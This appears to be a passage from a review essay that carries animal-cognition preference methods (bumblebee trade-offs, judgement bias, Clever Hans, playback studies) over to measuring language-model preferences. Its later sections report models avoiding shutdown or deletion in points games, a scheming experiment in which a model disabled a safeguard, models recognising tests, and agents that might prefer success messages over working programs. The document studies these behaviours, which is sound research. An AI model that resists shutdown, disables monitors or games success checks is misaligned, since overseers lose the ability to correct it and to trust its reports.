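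In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bumblebees would put up with heat to get sweeter food. They gave 41 bees two feeders with a 40% sugar solution and two alternatives with a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% solution, depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the first two to 55 °C. When all four held the same solution, heating cut the share of feeding at the hot feeders from 50% to 30%. The bees were more willing to put up with the heat when the cool feeders held weaker solutions.

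The group with equal sugar shows that the bees could detect the heat and preferred to avoid it. Without that group, researchers could not rule out that a bee at a hot feeder felt nothing. Gibbons and colleagues also marked the feeders with squares in colours that bees can tell apart. Landings without a drink were less than half as common in the last round of feeding as in the first, which suggests that the bees had learned the colours and were deciding before they touched either sugar or heat.

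The experiment is good evidence of how bees weigh two things, but much weaker evidence of what the heat feels like to them. Gibbons and colleagues say the result is consistent with pain but doesn't prove it. A measured trade-off also holds only for the conditions of the test. Dawkins's figure of three hours might have been one hour or six if the hens had dust-bathed that morning.

### Responses to ambiguous cues

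Judgement-bias tests are based on the observation that anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation is unclear. Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl turned this into a test for rats in 2004. A researcher teaches an animal that one cue, such as a low tone, means food and that another, such as a high tone, means something unpleasant, then plays a tone in between. An animal that responds as if food were coming counts as optimistic, and one that holds back counts as pessimistic.

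Unlike the other three methods, this one is meant to measure an animal's general mood and gives no direct evidence about any particular option. It might show, for instance, whether an animal benefits from getting what it chose. *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* (2019) tested this in hens. Some lived in plain pens of 1.5 square metres, while others had 9 square metres, with perches and platforms at various heights and sand and peat for dust-bathing. To check that hens preferred the larger pens, the researchers attached a copy of a plain pen to each one and recorded where the birds were every half hour during the day for 60 days. They corrected for area, since a hen wandering at random would spend six times as long in the larger space.

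Hens from the enriched pens startled far less than the other hens, but their judgement bias hardly differed. Perhaps the enriched pens made them calmer without making them more optimistic, or perhaps the judgement test wasn't sensitive enough to detect a difference. The pens very likely had some effect, because the hens from them startled so much less.

A positive result can be ambiguous too. Bumblebees that have just had an unexpected drop of sugar solution fly more readily to a cue of uncertain meaning. Some researchers have called this a sign of an emotion-like state, but *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) proposes that the sugar may just have increased the bees' appetite, which would also make them more willing to try doubtful flowers. The researcher also has to choose a cue that is ambiguous to the animal. A colour halfway between blue and green to a person may be plainly blue to a bee,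 in which case flying to it would not be a sign of optimism.

### Fitting a test to an animal's senses

Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He marked the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees and observed whether they touched the marks when they woke and saw themselves in a mirror. They did, which he took as evidence that they recognised themselves. Dogs fail this test, but they rely far more on smell than chimpanzees do and may not care about a spot of colour.

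In 2017, Alexandra Horowitz gave 36 dogs a smell-based version of the mirror test. The dogs could sniff canisters that held their own urine, their own urine with another smell added, or the urine of other dogs. They spent longer on their own scent when it had been altered, much as a chimpanzee takes an interest in its marked face. Gallup and James Anderson replied that this isn't compelling evidence of self-recognition. A dog might notice that a very familiar smell had changed without recognizing the smell as its own. The test still corrects the mirror test in a limited way, because it shows that dogs notice a change to their own "image" when they can perceive it through a sense they use.

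A better test reversed an earlier result with elephants. Researchers had given elephants sticks, but the elephants didn't use them to reach food, which suggested that they couldn't solve such problems by insight. Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) noticed that an elephant has to hold a stick in its trunk, which it also uses to smell and feel for the food. They hung fruit out of reach and left a large plastic cube in the yard. Kandula, a seven-year-old male at the National Zoo in Washington, pushed the cube under the fruit and stood on it. He later fetched the cube from other places and used other objects when it was missing. The other two elephants in the study didn't do this, so the study shows that one elephant has this ability but gives little evidence of how common it is.

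People sometimes miss an animal's signals because they can't perceive them. Rats make many of their calls above 20 kilohertz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. Special microphones can record these calls, and software can lower their pitch or display them as images. Researchers have used such equipment to distinguish calls at around 22 kilohertz, which rats often make when a predator is near, from calls at around 50 kilohertz, which they make when playing or when a familiar person tickles them.

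Even when an instrument makes a call audible, researchers have to work out what it means from what rats do before and after it. Male rats, for example, call at about 22 kilohertz after mating as well as when they are alarmed.

### Clever Hans

Animals can also pick up signals that people give unknowingly. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, apparently believed in the horse's ability, and Hans could answer other people too. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests in which Hans generally failed unless the questioner knew the answer and was visible to him.

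Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly when they finished asking, and raised their heads very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst found it hard to suppress these movements himself even after he knew about them. Zengiaro (2025) notes in *For a semiotic of opacity* that horses can detect facial movements of less than a fifth of a millimetre.

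Because Hans answered correctly, the people around him thought he understood the questions, and they overlooked an ability he did have. Researchers now try to prevent this mistake by not telling the handler the right answer, or by keeping the handler out of the animal's sight. The same worry later came up about the ape-language studies.

A similar mistake can happen when no one is questioning the animal. Some crows drop nuts on roads. The hard surface breaks the nuts by itself, but people had supposed that the crows wanted cars to crack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses this case to explain how an experiment can distinguish between explanations, by comparing what crows do when cars are coming with what they do when the road is empty. Daniel Cristol and colleagues made this comparison in 1997 and found that crows were no more likely to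 drop a nut when a car was coming.

### Playing calls back

Playback applies the same logic to animal calls. A researcher records a call, notes what was happening at the time and guesses what the call means. The researcher then plays the recording when none of that is happening, and watches whether listeners act as the guess predicts. The researcher also plays other recordings for comparison, to check whether any sudden noise would have the same effect.

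Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In a famous study published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of these calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call, so the calls alone were enough to prompt different responses.

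Machine learning can now search for patterns in more recordings than a person could listen to. Project CETI studies sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from the eastern Caribbean. They found that whales combine a set of rhythms with a set of tempos, stretch or shorten codas slightly to match one another, and sometimes add an extra click. In 2025, Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that codas also differ in sound quality in a way that resembles the difference between human vowels. Neither result shows what any coda means. Zengiaro explains that CETI intends to test possible meanings by playing generated codas to whales.

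NatureLM-audio, from the Earth Species Project, is more general. Its developers trained it on text and the sounds of birds, whales, bats and insects, so users can ask about a recording in ordinary language. They report that it can identify some species absent from its training data. This would help someone identify which animal is calling, and how its calls vary, before studying what it wants.

Google's DolphinGemma predicts the next sound in a sequence of dolphin calls, much as a language model predicts the next token. It works alongside CHAT, a device that divers use to play invented whistles for objects such as scarves and seaweed. In *Translating the Wild*, Zengiaro (2025) describes how the biologist Denise Herzing once heard the word "sargassum", a kind of seaweed, from the device after a dolphin whistled. The dolphin did nothing to suggest it wanted seaweed, so it may only have been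 copying the sound. Later analysis showed that many of the dolphins' whistles were at frequencies the device didn't pick up.

### Whether a signal means anything outside the animal's world

Zengiaro objects to these projects on biosemiotic grounds. On this view, a call has meaning only within the caller's Umwelt, so its meaning depends on the caller's body, its companions and what it is doing. A dolphin may make the same whistle while hunting with others and while playing, and mean something different each time. A program given only the sound will find a pattern and give it a human label. Zengiaro adds that AI has no Umwelt, so it can match signals with behaviour but can't interpret them.

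The point about context is a good one, but data can partly address it. The Wild Dolphin Project links its recordings to individual dolphins, their relationships and what they were doing, and a model can learn from all of that. The claim that only something with an Umwelt can interpret a sign is harder to test. It may also matter less than it seems, since people found out what a leopard alarm call makes vervets do without hearing it as a vervet does.

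Researchers can check whether animals respond to a pattern in their calls by playing recordings to them. In 2024, Michael Pardo and colleagues trained a program on 469 rumbles from African elephants to predict which elephant each rumble was addressed to. It was right 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% with scrambled data. But the program could have been using a pattern that elephants themselves ignore, so the researchers played recordings to 17 elephants. The elephants came towards the loudspeaker and called back sooner if the rumble had originally been addressed to them than if the same caller had been addressing another elephant.

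The elephants evidently heard a difference that the program had found, and Pardo and colleagues think it works like a name. The result of a playback test can still fit more than one translation, as Quine's linguist would expect. For example, a rumble that means "my sister" would also bring the right elephant if her sister made it. A true name should work when unrelated elephants use it, and the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers also couldn't isolate the part of a rumble that serves as the name, so they can't yet put one into a new call and see who answers.

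## Animal preference methods applied to AI systems

Researchers have adapted several of these methods for language models. A model can't push a weighted door, so they describe the options and their drawbacks in text and record which option the model picks.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind, a motivational trade-off. They told nine models that choosing 1, 2 or 3 would earn that many points, and that the goal was to win as many as possible. They also said that choosing 3 would bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. In a control game without pain, all nine models chose 3 every time. With pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ usually took the three points when the pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe, much as bumblebees weighed heat against sugar. Gemini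 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

The results changed when the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers. GPT-4o no longer switched clearly from taking points to avoiding pain at any level. Command R+ gave up the points to avoid intense pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating". A dislike of pain wouldn't explain that, so the word itself probably affected the choice.

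The bees felt real heat, while the models were only given a sentence about pain. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but they don't claim that the models feel anything.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared language models' stated preferences with their choices. They first asked three Claude models, 300 times each, which topics the models would like to discuss. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

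The researchers then built a text environment of four rooms with 20 letters in each. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, the model could explore and read freely for 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7.

In some sessions, Tagliabue and Dung introduced coins after the agent had read four letters. The agent either paid to enter a room (20 coins for the favourite topics, 2 for the criticism) or earned coins for entering (2 for the favourite topics, 20 for the criticism). Each model had ten sessions of each type. The table gives the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. A share of 25% would mean no preference in sessions without coins, but with coins it could still reflect a liking for the favourite topics, because the agent paid less or earned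 more by choosing the criticism.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The models' stated preferences therefore matched their choices in two of the three cases. When criticism paid the most, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters from its favourite room, but the other two models read more criticism.

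The coins are a poor measure of how much the models wanted something, because they could only buy entry to rooms. In every paying session with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it never had to give up one visit to afford another. An agent could also earn coins by walking in and out of a room without reading the letters there. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per session. In one session, Opus 4 wrote that it should resist collecting coins and stayed in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung take such differences between models as a sign that the letters still influenced them.

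Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after five or six minutes and reported that it had read everything, though it had read about 10 of the 80 letters. It had more likely lost track of how many letters there were than become bored or satisfied, as someone watching might have thought. The software gave the total only at the start and kept only the agent's last 100 actions. When the researchers added the total to the prompt, the model took it as an instruction to read all 80. Sonnet 4 got into similar loops, and described one as "a curious state of completion".

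In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a wellbeing questionnaire of 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. They then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, such as asking for the reply in a code block, putting an unrelated dialogue first, or telling the model to dislike cats.

| Model | Average score with the plain prompt | Average scores with altered prompts |
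|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 194 to 204 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 172 to 202 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 194 to 253 |
| Hermes 3 (based on Llama 3.1) | 161 | 155 to 183 |

Asking for a block of code raised Opus 4's score by 26 points. But under most wordings, a model's answers to the 42 statements were consistent with each other, even though a fresh copy answered each one. The wording seems to have affected which of several consistent self-descriptions the model gave. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire doesn't track a single stable state.

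### The dispute over coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that larger models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then looked for the utilities, or numerical values, that best predicted the choices:

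chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity.

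Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reused the points game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system: less computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, the model could give up a point for free time. They tested eight models on all six versions. Of the 48 combinations, only 5 showed what they considered a coherent preference, and 26 showed no trade-off.

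A model that shows no trade-off may still be coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points under every threat except deletion, which it avoided at any probability above zero. Someone who cared only about points and survival would do the same. Under four of the threats, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them, but the researchers classed these trade-offs as weak because the change was neither smooth nor in a single step.

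Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoided shutdown only to win points in later rounds. If so, telling them that this was the final round should have removed their reason to avoid it. The results didn't fit that explanation well.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) again used choices between pairs of outcomes, but made them part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For a typical pair, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so an outcome worth four times as much as another in one task could be worth about ten times as much in another.

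These shifts can affect important choices. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings. The model may have been choosing what suited the essay, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a guess about what the user expects.

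The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Models rank very different outcomes quite consistently (for example, saving a life above receiving money). They are less consistent when ranking similar outcomes or judging how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another. The studies used different outcomes, models and question formats, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the format.

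### Changing only the instrument

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models using five question formats. The outcomes included shutdown, criticism and the loss of memory between conversations. The first format was a choice between two outcomes. The second and third were versions of the points game, one with intensity in numbers and the other with intensity in words. In the fourth, the model stated how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another, and in the fifth it predicted its own next choice. Hung repeated every measurement five times.

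Suppose one model dislikes shutdown more than another does. If this difference appears with all five instruments, it probably reflects the models. If it appears with one and disappears with another, it depends on the instrument. Hung estimated the variance from differences that persisted across instruments at 0.0279 and the variance from differences that changed with the instrument at 0.1963:

0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 0.876

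So 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. Random error alone would produce some apparent dependence, but in simulated data with no real instrument effect, the figure averaged 28% and exceeded 36.5% only about one time in twenty.

The 87.6% figure covers only differences between models, so it does not mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the question format. The variance from preferences that the models shared across instruments was 0.1883, compared with 0.0279 for stable differences between them.

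Hung also calculated how reliably the study measured those differences. A reliability of 1 would mean that a new set of instruments would find exactly the same differences. The formula is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + I ÷ instruments + R ÷ (instruments × repeats))

M and I are the two variances above, and R is the random variation between repeats, 0.3279. With five instruments and five repeats:

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 ÷ 5 + 0.3279 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.348

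A single instrument used once would have a reliability of only about 0.05. The usual standard for decisions about an individual case is 0.80, which would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. Adding repeats helps much less than adding instruments, because repeats reduce only the random variation. Doubling the repeats would raise reliability from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

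The figure of 38 holds only if new instruments resemble the first five, some of which were near-duplicates. Rankings from choices between outcomes correlated at 0.99 with rankings from predictions of those choices, and rankings from the two points games correlated at 0.86. But the rankings from choices between outcomes correlated at only 0.01 with those from the numerical points game. Adding more versions of the same question would therefore achieve little. Even high reliability wouldn't show that the instruments measured preferences, since they could all share the same bias.

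Differences between models had a reliability of 0.894 for human oversight, but zero for deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories. This matters because Anthropic has promised to interview its models before retiring them and publish their answers.

Hung's main calculation required a score in every cell of the design, so it left out three of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions, and every usable answer it gave about exchange rates was zero. Hermes 3 often reached the limit on answer length, and Llama 3.1 also had missing scores. Claude's refusals might express a preference, but the method can use only numerical answers.

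Hung did the study alone during a short research event and collected all the answers in 102 minutes. He planned a behavioural test but didn't build it, and all five instruments consisted of questions, so the results don't show whether a model's answers would match its choices in an environment like the four rooms.

### Advice from research on animal minds

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend learning from comparative cognition, the study of how different animals think. Researchers in that field have both underestimated and overestimated animals. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object because they were following the container that researchers used to move it. Similarly, language models seemed bad at adding large numbers partly because of where tokenisers split the digits. Splitting the numbers from right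 to left improved the results considerably. Clever Hans is the standard example of an animal whose abilities were overestimated.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), give five principles for testing language models:

- Design control conditions as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
- Vary the test materials.
- Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
- Distinguish behaviour from the mechanism that produces it.
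- Adapt the test to what the subject can do.

An early draft of *Position* describes chimpanzees that were more than 90% accurate at picking the shape they had just seen. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules rather than the general idea of matching. Pigeons memorised the answers to a similar task when there were 24 pictures, but used a general rule when there were hundreds. A model that avoids shutdown in one familiar scenario may likewise have learned only a response to that scenario. This problem is less likely with the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used than with Hung's 15.

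Animal researchers sometimes add the word "functional" to distinguish a behaviour from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats functionally teach their pups to hunt by giving them injured prey, whether or not the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. An AI system could likewise have a functional preference, which is enough for it to have values in the sense used here.

### Washoe, Koko and Nim

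In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues warn that AI researchers may be repeating the mistakes of ape-language research. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla called Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs. Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for chimpanzees in the wild.

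Terrace then recorded Nim's sessions, analysed them systematically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was just 16 signs repeating a request for an orange in no particular order. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results. Washoe's "water bird" is also less impressive than it sounds, because she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

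Summerfield and colleagues blame excitement about the idea, researchers' attachment to their animals, reliance on anecdotes, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar problems in research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and described it as scheming when it disabled a safeguard. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better control conditions, clearer hypotheses and less language that attributes human thoughts to models. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stronger evidence about it.

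Tagliabue and Dung defend practices that this warning discourages, such as quoting their agents' diaries at length and using words like "compulsion". They argue that descriptive observation can suggest experiments, and that everyday mental terms are short and easy to understand even if they turn out not to describe what happens inside a model.

The comparison with apes may also be too harsh on safety research, which often has a narrower aim. One verified case of an agent disabling its monitor shows that this can happen, whereas one striking phrase from Washoe couldn't show that she had mastered language. Developers may need to act on such a case before anyone has measured how often the behavior occurs, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that publishing preliminary findings early can be useful. A single case is much weaker evidence that a system has a stable goal, since that depends on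 what the system does in many other situations.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these lessons. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are invented.

An overseer may want to know whether a coding agent values working programs or success messages. Before testing the agent, the overseer lists several goals that would fit its past behaviour. Some should involve tokens or steps, such as finishing in as few tool calls as possible. The overseer then writes down what an agent with each goal would choose, and allows that none of the goals may fit.

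The next step is to vary cues that people would overlook. Two success messages can look identical on a screen but differ by an invisible character that changes their tokens. The overseer could also change the message's position, the length of the log or the timestamps. The overseer should test separately whether the agent can detect each change. Otherwise the overseer could mistake a failure to notice for indifference, as could have happened with the hens in Dawkins's first experiment.

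Researchers should then offer the agent the same choice on different timescales. The agent could take a quick patch now or wait for a proper repair, which could take 50 more tool calls, 40 minutes or three days. To separate steps from clock time, one version could require 50 quick calls and another a single 40-minute call. Researchers should run each version with and without giving the agent a clock. An agent that dislikes extra steps may not mind a three-day delay if it receives no tokens during that time.

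When a preference test offers delayed rewards, the agent should actually go through the delays. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers followed the usual human pattern, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few months and more slowly after that. But GPT-4o would neither wait nor receive any money, so its answers may show only how people write about such choices.

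Prices should be in something the system itself spends, such as tokens, tool calls or space in its context window. The agent would have a fixed budget that it also needed for other work, and would pay when it received the result, so it couldn't collect a reward by walking in and out of a room. Suppose it chooses a working program over a bare success message 90 times out of 100 when both cost 2,000 tokens. If it still does so 85 times when the working program costs 8,000, it probably values working programs highly. The overseer should also raise the price of the message alone, in case the agent simply avoids anything expensive, and show the remaining budget at every step. (Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had no coins when it had plenty.)

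Finally, the overseer would compare the agent's choices, its words and its internal activity. If the agent wants working programs, it should choose them and say that it prefers them. Strengthening the internal feature that responds to success messages shouldn't make it accept a success message without a working program. The overseer would report any disagreement instead of averaging the three measures.

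Agreement among the three kinds of measurement is good evidence because they can fail in different ways, but it isn't proof. Training might have shaped what the agent says and what it chooses in tests without affecting what it does elsewhere. Requiring all three to agree would also miss any preference that the agent can't put into words. That limitation is reasonable when an overseer is deciding whether to trust an agent, but when the overseer is looking for dangers, a warning from any one of the three should be enough to investigate.

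### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Unlike hens, language models have probably learned about these tests from their training text. They can also infer that a test may be under way. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were given records of conversations and were good at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

In the pilot for the four rooms, Opus 4 often suggested that the critical letters were a test. It didn't do so in the main experiment, perhaps because Tagliabue and Dung had changed the tone of the letters, but it may still have suspected a test without saying so. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but an overseer can't assume that it will.

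Another difference is that a model may be imitating people. It might give up points to avoid severe pain because the people in its training text would. A preference that began as imitation can still be a value if it steadily guides the model's choices. But it may stop guiding them in situations that people rarely write about, so human-like answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of how the model would answer unfamiliar ones. This is another reason to measure preferences by how many tokens or how much context space a model will give up, since it has fewer human answers to copy.

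It is also unclear what counts as the subject. Hung cites work by Long, Sebo and colleagues that distinguishes the model (the trained network), the instance (one running copy) and the persona (the character it presents). Researchers who test hens know whether they have tested one bird twenty times or twenty birds once. With twenty AI conversations, the answer depends on which of these three they count as the subject. Tagliabue and Dung mention the view that each conversation creates a separate individual. If that view is right, their questionnaire combined the answers of 42 individuals into one score.

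An overseer can avoid part of this problem by testing the same combination of network, standing instructions and tools that people will use. Testing the network alone may not be enough. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 share pre-training, but the correlation between their preferences in Hung's study was only 0.05. However, Hermes gave so few usable answers that noise could explain the low correlation.

AI systems also have an advantage as subjects, because researchers can copy them, reset them and run them again. Once Dawkins's caged hens had tried the outdoor run, she couldn't undo that experience and retest the same birds. With an AI agent, a researcher could start two copies from the same point, let only one try an option, and compare their later choices. The researcher could also return an agent to the moment before a decision and change a single token. But copies share the same biases, so rerunning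 one question many times gives a precise answer only to that question.
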